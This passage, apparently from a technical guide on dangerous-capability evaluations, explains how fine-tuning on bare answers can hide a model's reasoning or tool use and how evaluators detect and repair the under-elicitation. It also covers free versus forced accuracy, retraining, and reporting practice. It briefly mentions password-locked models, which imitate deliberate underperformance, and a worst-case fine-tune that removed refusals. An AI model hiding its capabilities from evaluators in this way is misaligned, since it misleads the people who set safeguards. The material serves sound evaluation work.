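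The recovery was incomplete. On one set of conversations that needed calls over several turns, the original model scored 63.5%, the prover zero, and the retrained prover 17.5%. All 100 training records used the search tool, which probably explains why the retrained prover called tools that did not fit the request. The training run was also substantial despite the small dataset, since it made 128 passes through those records.

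The loss of tool use had hidden some of the prover's ability to prove theorems. With 32 attempts per problem, it solved 21.5% of ProofNet, a set of university-level theorems. This rose to 25.8% after training on 100 search records and 28.0% after 1,000. After training on 100 records, 36 of the 48 problems it solved had a proof that used at least one theorem absent from all its attempts without the search tool. On miniF2F, an easier set for this model, training on those records lowered the score from 84.0% to 82.0%.

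No available model could write these records alone. Qwen3-32B could search but rarely wrote a valid proof, while the prover wrote good proofs but did not search. Chung and colleagues therefore kept Qwen3-32B's searches, had the prover write the final proof, and discarded any record whose proof failed or used none of the theorems found. An evaluator could combine two models in the same way when the more skilled one has stopped using its tools.

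*Trajectory Supervision for Continual Tool-Use Learning in LLMs* (Reddy B, Chatterjee and Bhatta, 2026) reports a small pilot that removed earlier calls and results from both the training and the test prompts. The model still had to write the next call, so this was not answer-only training. It got the whole call right 39.2% of the time without the history and 56.9% with it. With the history, it chose the wrong tool less often (12 times versus 102) but more often wrote a malformed call or none (101 times versus 45). The version with the history trained on 25% more tokens, and each version had only one run. Some calls may also depend on earlier results, so the history could have helped at test time regardless of the training.

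Tool use can persist when the training data includes direct answers. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports training Qwen3-4B on a mixture of direct answers and tool calls, chosen according to how the model did on each question without tools. The model made 0.94 calls per task before training, 0.95 after 900 examples, and 1.00 after 6,000. The examples with calls may have been enough to preserve tool use, which answer-only data would not do.

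### When full records do not raise the score

Keeping the steps in the training data prevents one kind of failure, but the fine-tuned model can still score below the prompted one. *Execution-First Synthetic Tool-Use Trace Generation for LLM Agents* (2026) describes training Qwen3.5-9B on records with reasoning, calls and answers. The trained model completed fewer answers than the original did with its reasoning mode on, and its answers matched the reference text less closely. Results were better when the loss covered the calls and answers but not the reasoning. This fits the earlier evidence that imitating unfamiliar reasoning can disrupt a model's own reasoning. For a model that already reasons by default, an evaluator should try both versions on the development tasks.

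Demonstrations with many tool calls caused a larger drop in the study by Hu and colleagues. After SFT on demonstrations that mostly contained four or more calls, the model scored 43.5% with tools available and 63.5% without them. It had learned to call tools, but the calls were often unhelpful. RL, which rewards only the result, raised the score with tools to 66.2%, partly by reducing the share of questions on which the model used a tool from 51% to 5%. Making fewer calls can therefore be an improvement, so evaluators should also compare accuracy with and without tools.

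OpenAI faced the same measurement problem before releasing GPT-OSS. Anyone can fine-tune a downloadable model, so the company wanted to know how capable a skilled, well-funded attacker could make GPT-OSS in biology and cybersecurity. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, relied mainly on RL in which the model alternated between reasoning, calling tools and reading the results. They used the highest reasoning setting in both training and testing, and report that the process largely preserved the model's reasoning.

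The trained model improved on many of the biology tests, partly because it no longer refused and partly because it had become more capable. In cybersecurity, the gain was small enough to be due to chance. Wallace and colleagues also tried SFT there, using only records of successful attempts by a stronger internal model. In a second version, they had GPT-OSS reword every message to bring the text closer to its own style. Neither version improved the results.

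These records included the actions as well as the answers, so missing steps can't explain the lack of improvement. Rewording a record changes only its style, so the decisions in it still come from the other model. Wallace and colleagues point out that GPT-OSS had already been trained extensively as an agent, which may have left little for more training to add. Its remaining failures were mostly general, such as misjudging time limits, dropping promising approaches, and giving up and guessing. Answer-only training can produce some of the same behaviour, so an evaluator who sees an agent guess after fine-tuning should check how often the prompted model guessed on the same tasks.

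## Checking and repairing a fine-tuned model before reporting its score

A fine-tuned model may score below the prompted original because it skips its reasoning, stops before reaching an answer, ignores its tools, or puts a correct answer where the grader doesn't look. These causes need different repairs. An evaluator can look for the cause with five checks, starting with the cheapest:

1. Read the model's responses.
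2. Track response length, valid traces and tool calls at each checkpoint (a version of the model saved during training).
3. Run the fine-tuned model with the best original prompt.
4. Compare its accuracy with and without its reasoning block opened for it.
5. Retrain it briefly on the format of reasoning.

All five should use the development tasks, because repairing a model after reading its test responses biases its score on the test tasks.

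### Reading responses and tracking checkpoints

The most useful comparison is between the two models' responses to tasks that the prompted model solved and the fine-tuned model failed. If the prompted model worked through six steps and the fine-tuned model wrote only a number, training has probably taught it to skip the working. If both reasoned at length and the fine-tuned model used the wrong formula, its reasoning may have got worse.

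METR (2024), a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, sorts these failures into real and spurious ones in its elicitation guidelines. A mistake about a difficult technical concept is a real failure. A spurious failure is weak evidence of what the model can do and is easy to fix on any task. It recurs in the same direction, and an attentive person with no expertise in the subject can spot it. One of METR's examples is an agent that submits an answer without checking it, despite having plenty of tokens left. Skipped reasoning is usually a spurious failure too.

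METR classifies guessing a fact instead of looking it up as a tradeoff, because a model trained to look everything up would do worse on other tasks. A model that has stopped calling tools may therefore be harder to repair than one that has stopped reasoning step by step. METR calls its recommendations informed guesses and had not confirmed by experiment that failures fall into the groups it describes.

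A faulty chat template can also degrade a model's responses in ways that are hard to see in an average score. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends running a few tasks first and comparing the results with published scores.

The next step is to find out when the responses changed. The table suggests how to read the measurements from successive checkpoints.

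| Change during training | Likely explanation | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer valid traces, but accuracy holds or rises | The task may not need a separate trace | Compare with the best prompted score before repairing anything |
| Fewer valid traces, shorter responses and lower accuracy | The model is skipping its reasoning | Open the reasoning block and test again |
| More truncated traces, with responses at the token limit | The model reasons for too long or repeats itself | Read the endings, then raise the limit if the model isn't looping |
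| More truncated traces, with short responses | The model stops inside the reasoning block | Look for answers inside the block and check the template |
| Fewer tool calls and lower accuracy | The model is guessing or answering from memory | Check whether it still calls tools when told to |
| Lower accuracy and no other change | The reasoning is worse, or the grader misreads the answers | Grade a sample by hand |

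The first checkpoint should come very early. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned*, Sheikh (2026) took models that normally wrote out a search for the solution to an arithmetic puzzle and trained them further on bare answers to other puzzles. After about five updates of 32 examples each, half of their responses began with the answer. Sheikh detected this by generating only the first eight tokens of four responses per problem. An evaluator can run such a short check after almost every update.

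### Rerunning the original prompt

Evaluators often test a fine-tuned model with the same short prompt they used in training. That prompt may now cue the model to answer without showing its reasoning, so they should also test it with the best prompt from the baseline.

If the original prompt restores the prompted score, the model can still reason and the training prompt was lowering its score. A partial recovery, like Llama-3-8B's on GSM8K after Lobo and colleagues trained it on medical answers, suggests that the training prompt caused only part of the drop.

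The original prompt can also make things worse. After the same model was trained on common-sense answers, prompting it to reason made it do worse on medical questions. If the responses have broken down, reading them will help more than rewording the prompt again.

### Free and forced accuracy

Free accuracy is a model's accuracy when it generates the whole response itself. Forced accuracy is its accuracy when the evaluator starts the response with the marker that opens the reasoning block and the model continues from there. If the template already includes that marker, as Olmo-3-7B's does, an ordinary test measures forced accuracy, and the evaluator has to remove the marker to measure free accuracy.

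Let q be the share of free responses in which the model opens the block, w its accuracy with the block open, and d its accuracy otherwise. If opening the block for the model works as well as letting it choose to, then

forced accuracy − free accuracy = w − [qw + (1 − q)d] = (1 − q)(w − d)

The gap is large when the model rarely opens the reasoning block but can't solve the task without it. This comparison uses the same questions in both conditions, whereas comparing accuracy between responses with and without valid traces does not.

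Sheikh measured both kinds of accuracy on 221 competition mathematics problems. After a short, intense round of training on everyday instructions, none of the 9-billion-parameter models he checked opened its reasoning block by itself, and their free accuracy was between 22% and 34%. One of them, with no earlier reasoning training, still solved 95.6% of the problems when the block was opened for it. Measuring only free accuracy would have understated that model's ability by more than 60 percentage points.

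The results point to different repairs:

- If forced accuracy matches the prompted score and free accuracy is much lower, the model can still reason but has stopped choosing to. The evaluator can test it with the block open, or train again with a mask or with traces in the data.
- If both are much lower than the prompted score, opening the block isn't enough. The model may stop early, repeat itself or reason badly.
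- If forced accuracy is lower than free accuracy, the model does better without a trace or no longer handles an open block properly. Mendi and Bent's smaller model did worse when they started its response with the opening of a trace.

The original model needs the same two tests. Before fine-tuning, the model in Sheikh's experiment scored 74.7% free and 94.7% forced. If an evaluator compared that free score with a fine-tuned model's forced score, a 20-point loss in the forced score would look like no loss.

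### How repeated solutions made reasoning fragile

Sheikh's main experiment shows that forcing can fail even when the model could still reason well after a little more training. It tested whether repeated training on the same worked solutions makes a model's reasoning easier to lose later. Some reasoning models are trained this way. The s1 recipe makes five passes over about a thousand solutions, and LIMO, a similar recipe, makes fifteen passes over its set.

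The models all started as Qwen3.5-9B-Base and trained on correct solutions that it had written itself, so the solutions taught it little that was new. Each model received 140 updates of 32 examples, with different texts:

- The drilled model saw 579 solutions, one per problem, about eight times each.
- The once-trained model saw 4,480 different solutions once each.
- The fresh-solution model saw the drilled model's 579 problems just as often, but with a different correct solution at almost every visit.

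Sheikh then trained the models further on material that did not teach them to solve mathematics problems. The mildest stage was one pass through 8,544 everyday instructions with human-written responses. Two harsher stages lasted only twenty updates but used three times the learning rate. One used some of the same instructions, and the other used short programming puzzles with bare answers. The table gives forced accuracy on the competition problems, in per cent.

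| Model | Before the later stage | After one pass of instructions | After harsh instruction training | After harsh answer-only training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained base | 94.7 | 94.5 | 95.6 | 91.7 |
| Drilled | 95.4 | 86.0 | 59.3 | 22.5 |
| Once-trained | 94.6 | 94.8 | 94.7 | 94.8 |
| Fresh-solution | 94.6 | 95.0 | 94.9 | 94.2 |

The four models scored almost the same before the later stage, so an ordinary test would not have identified the fragile one. Afterwards, only the drilled model lost much accuracy. The fresh-solution model had just as few problems and kept its score, so the damage came from repeating the same texts rather than from having too few problems.

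The untrained base is the closest match to a model that an evaluator fine-tunes directly on final answers alone. It lost only 3 points with the block open. But the fine-tuning lasted only twenty updates and used puzzles unlike the mathematics test, so longer training on problems similar to the test's might do more harm.

Free accuracy reflected only part of the difference between models. After the harsh instruction training, the drilled and once-trained models were 9.7 points apart when they answered freely, but 35.4 points apart when the reasoning block was opened for them. Neither model opened the block by itself, so the free scores mostly measured accuracy without reasoning. After the answer-only training, the once-trained model still scored 74.2% when answering freely, often by reasoning in ordinary text outside the block.

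The drilled model's responses show why forcing failed. After answer-only training, its median response was 103 tokens, compared with 1,294 for the once-trained model, and 97% of its responses ended inside the reasoning block. About 10% of its responses gave the correct number outside the box the grader checks. Accepting those would raise its score from 22.5% to 32.2%, so misplaced answers account for only a small part of the loss.

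Sheikh also repeated the experiment with traces from GPT-OSS-120B instead of the model's own solutions. The drilled model's forced accuracy fell to 33.7% after the harsh instruction training and 1.1% after the answer-only training, while models trained on unrepeated traces stayed above 94%.

One measurement did distinguish the drilled model before it lost any accuracy. Sheikh calculated the drop in the probability each model assigned to the original model's reasoning. The drop averaged 0.111 nats per token for the drilled model, which makes each token about 10% less likely, and 0.0004 for the once-trained model. But this measure doesn't reliably predict damage. Another model, trained once on solutions written with less randomness, had a drop of 0.082 and lost almost no accuracy in the later stages.

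An evaluator usually doesn't know how often a developer repeated its training texts, but can avoid adding to the weakness that repetition causes. When training on a model's own correct attempts, collecting several solutions per problem is better than repeating one. Mixing in earlier solutions may also help. In a gentler round of instruction training where earlier solutions made up two of every 32 examples, the drilled model lost only 1.1 points more than the once-trained model, compared with 13.1 points more without them. Sheikh did not test mixing in earlier solutions during the harsh stages.

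### Restoring reasoning with a little more training

Before retraining the drilled model, Sheikh tried to make it write longer responses. Whenever a response was shorter than 1,024 tokens or lacked a boxed answer, the test software removed the ending, added "Wait" and let the model continue, up to eight times. This raised accuracy from 59.3% to 71.7% after instruction training, but only from 22.5% to 26.1% after answer-only training. It also lowered the untrained base's score by about 9 points after answer-only training, so evaluators should not assume that making a model write more is harmless.

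Retraining worked much better. Sheikh trained the damaged models on the original model's correct solutions to new mathematics problems. In a separate test, he trained them on the original model's responses to general chat prompts, generated with the reasoning block already opened. These responses taught the damaged models to open the block, reason, close it and answer, but contained almost no mathematics. The table gives forced accuracy on the competition problems, in per cent.

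| Model and later stage | Before retraining | After 1 update | After 5 updates | After 20 updates | After 20 updates on format only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drilled on its own solutions, harsh instructions | 59.3 | 84.7 | 93.9 | 94.3 | 94.0 |
| Drilled on its own solutions, answer-only | 22.5 | 51.0 | 92.8 | 93.3 | 92.3 |
| Drilled on GPT-OSS traces, harsh instructions | 33.7 | 76.4 | 93.1 | 93.3 | Not tested |
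| Drilled on GPT-OSS traces, answer-only | 1.1 | 21.6 | 91.5 | 93.0 | Not tested |
| Once-trained, harsh instructions | 94.7 | 95.2 | 94.3 | 94.6 | Not tested |

Sheikh expresses the recovery as a share of the gap between the damaged model and the once-trained model after the same later stage. For the drilled model after answer-only training, five updates closed

(92.8 − 22.5) / (94.8 − 22.5) = 97%

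of the gap. Those five updates used only 160 examples. The once-trained model hardly changed under the same training, so the new solutions were not simply raising every model's score. The recovery from format-only training is even stronger evidence that the drilled model still had its mathematical skill, as expected if fine-tuning adds only a thin change on top of an ability.

An evaluator can repeat this test by retraining the fine-tuned model on a few hundred of the original model's own responses, written with the reasoning block open, to prompts unrelated to the capability test. A quick recovery would mean that the fine-tuning caused the low score. The evaluator should also retrain the original model in the same way as a control, in case the new examples improve it too. Whatever the fine-tuning was supposed to teach should be retested as well, because retraining might undo those gains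 along with the damage, and Sheikh tracked only the mathematics score during retraining.

If retraining doesn't help, the damage to the model may be deeper, or the retraining may have been too short or of the wrong kind. Either way, the original model's prompted score shows that it could do the tasks.

These results come from a preprint by a single author, and most of the experiments used one 9-billion-parameter model. Sheikh trained only small sets of added weights and never changed the original ones, which may make recovery easier than after full fine-tuning. The original model also solved nearly all the test problems, so the experiment provides little evidence about training that teaches a new skill.

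After harsh instruction training, the drilled model lost more points than the once-trained model across four sets of repeated solutions, but the gap ranged from 12.6 to 61.1 points. Drilled versions of a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano also lost more. Sheikh recorded 70 predictions before running the experiments. Those about the main effect and its cause held, but 17 others failed at least in part.

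The larger Qwen model also shows that a model can be fragile without repeated solutions. The forced accuracy of its untrained base fell from 96.0% to 48.1% after the harsh instruction training. Forcing is therefore a useful test, but it can still miss much of a model's ability.

### Choosing which score to report

Evaluators should first treat a fine-tuned score below the prompted score as a sign of failed elicitation. The model has already done the tasks when prompted, so a poor result after fine-tuning doesn't show that it lacked the ability. The lower score is the right estimate only of how well that particular fine-tuned model will perform as trained, for example in a product.

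To estimate what a model can do, the evaluator should compare all the candidate methods on the development tasks, including the prompted original, the fine-tuned model with its reasoning block left free and with it forced, and any repaired versions. The method with the highest development score is used for the main estimate. The evaluator then runs that method and the prompted original once on the test tasks and publishes both the prompted and the fine-tuned scores, even if one is embarrassing.

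Sometimes the method chosen on the development tasks scores lower on the test tasks than the prompted original. A small difference may be due to chance. If the paired comparison shows a clear difference, the development tasks probably don't represent the test well, and the evaluator needs new tasks to settle which method is better. Until then, anyone deciding on safeguards should take the higher score into account.

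It would be simpler to run every method on the test tasks and report the highest score, but that score is biased upwards, just as it is when an evaluator picks the best of many prompts. Suppose two methods are equally good, and on 200 test tasks there are 56 that only one of them solves. Chance then moves the difference between their scores by about

s = √56 / 200 = 3.7 percentage points

and the higher score exceeds the true accuracy by an average of

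s / √(2π) = 1.5 percentage points

If twelve methods are equally good and every pair disagrees this much, the average excess is about 4 points. An evaluator who tests three checkpoints with two prompts, each with the block free and forced, already has twelve methods. The bias almost disappears when one method is much better than the rest, because chance then rarely changes which method scores highest.

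The size of this bias depends on how many methods the evaluator tried, so a model tested with more methods would look more capable than an equally good one tested with fewer. A safety evaluator might still accept the bias, since understating a capability is more dangerous than overstating it, but readers can more easily judge an unbiased score with an explicit safety margin added.

### What to publish about the training

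Readers need enough detail to see whether fine-tuning could have changed how the model works. The table lists the minimum.

| Part of the evaluation | What to state |
|---|---|
| Prompted baseline | The prompt, reasoning setting, token limit and attempts per task, and how many prompts the evaluator tried |
| Training data | The number of examples, who or what wrote them, and whether each has a full trace, an empty block or no block |
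| Loss | Which tokens the mask excludes, and whether the software averages over tokens or examples |
| Training run | Which weights changed, the learning rate, batch size, number of updates, passes through the data and number of runs |
| Checkpoints | Development accuracy, response length, tool calls per task, and the shares of valid, empty, missing and truncated traces |
| Final comparison | Free and forced accuracy for both models, and the paired difference with its uncertainty |
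| Repairs | Every repair the evaluator tried, including those that failed |

Publishing one complete training sequence, with all its markers visible, would let readers check the format. For dangerous subjects, the evaluator can replace the question and answer with harmless ones.

The learning rate matters more than its usual place in an appendix suggests. In Sheikh's experiment, the drilled model lost 12.6 points more than the once-trained model after twenty updates of instruction training at the lower rate. After twenty updates at three times that rate, it lost 36.2 points more. Sixty updates at the lower rate add up to the same total step size, but the difference was only 13.1 points. A report that gives the number of training examples but not the learning rate therefore omits one of the main factors that might have caused a model to lose its reasoning.

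The International Network also recommends recording which settings the evaluator discarded and why, and keeping full logs along with the model version and code. It describes preregistration as best practice, with evaluators documenting and approving their experiments before they start work on the model. For example, an evaluator could state in advance that they will run a forced test if the share of valid traces falls below 80%. That would make it harder to investigate only surprisingly low scores.

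### How current guidance compares

Official guidance already supports much of this procedure, although it covers prompts and settings more than damage from fine-tuning. The strongest requirement is in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the code requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation that minimises under-elicitation and matches what people who might misuse the model could do. The code lists fine-tuning as an example. A developer that fine-tuned a model on bare answers and relied on a lower score would have used a listed method without achieving its purpose.

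METR's guidelines date from March 2024 but address the problem more directly. METR asks for at least basic fine-tuning for following instructions and using tools, and tells evaluators to use the highest-performing version of the model. It also says that performance after elicitation should certainly be higher than the baseline, so a fine-tuned score below the prompted score doesn't meet the guidelines.

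METR is more permissive about test tasks than the rule above. Evaluators may run several versions and select the one that shows the highest capabilities, and they may fix spurious failures during the test or count those runs as successes. This reduces the risk of missing a capability but allows the upward bias. As safeguards, METR requires evaluators to explain each failure in writing and declare that they know of no easy way to improve performance dramatically. An evaluator who had a much higher prompted score and reported only the fine-tuned one could not honestly declare this.

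METR also recommends trying the whole procedure on a reference model, and suggests a password-locked model as a further check. An evaluator with answer-only data could fine-tune a locked model on that data and see whether the score reached the level the password unlocks. If the score fell short on tasks that need reasoning, the data would be unsuitable for the real test too.

*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, published by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2025, calls for an appropriate baseline, a pilot study, no leakage between training and test data, and a search for egregious failures. Its instructions also include trying every promising prompting technique, such as step-by-step reasoning, and reporting negative results within the team. Its list of methods covers prompts, tools, repeated attempts and ways of organising agents, but not fine-tuning. The advice on baselines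 and failures still applies to a fine-tuned model, but an evaluator would have to add the checks on reasoning blocks and loss masks.

The International Network's 2026 document builds partly on a draft from NIST, the US standards agency. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on that draft until March 31, 2026. The network recommends dividing the tasks into three separate sets: two to five tasks for exploration, typically 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% for the final score. This prevents the bias that comes from choosing a method on the test tasks, but it can leave too few tasks to compare two models. With 50 final tasks, a 12-point drop like the one in the earlier example would have a margin of error of about 14 points either way. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says the number of tasks in each set usually matters more.

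Outsiders need the same detail to judge developers' reports. The Future of Life Institute compares the practice of eight developers with the EU code. One entry records flexible token limits in hacking tests and results from five attempts in weapons-related tests. These details help readers judge the developer's effort, but not whether fine-tuning preserved the model's reasoning. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template that developers can adapt, based mainly on the EU code. The forum post *model evals for dangerous capabilities* recommends that developers publish details of their fine-tuning, prompting and step-by-step reasoning so that observers can judge the elicitation. OpenAI's GPT-OSS study included some of this information, including the reasoning setting.
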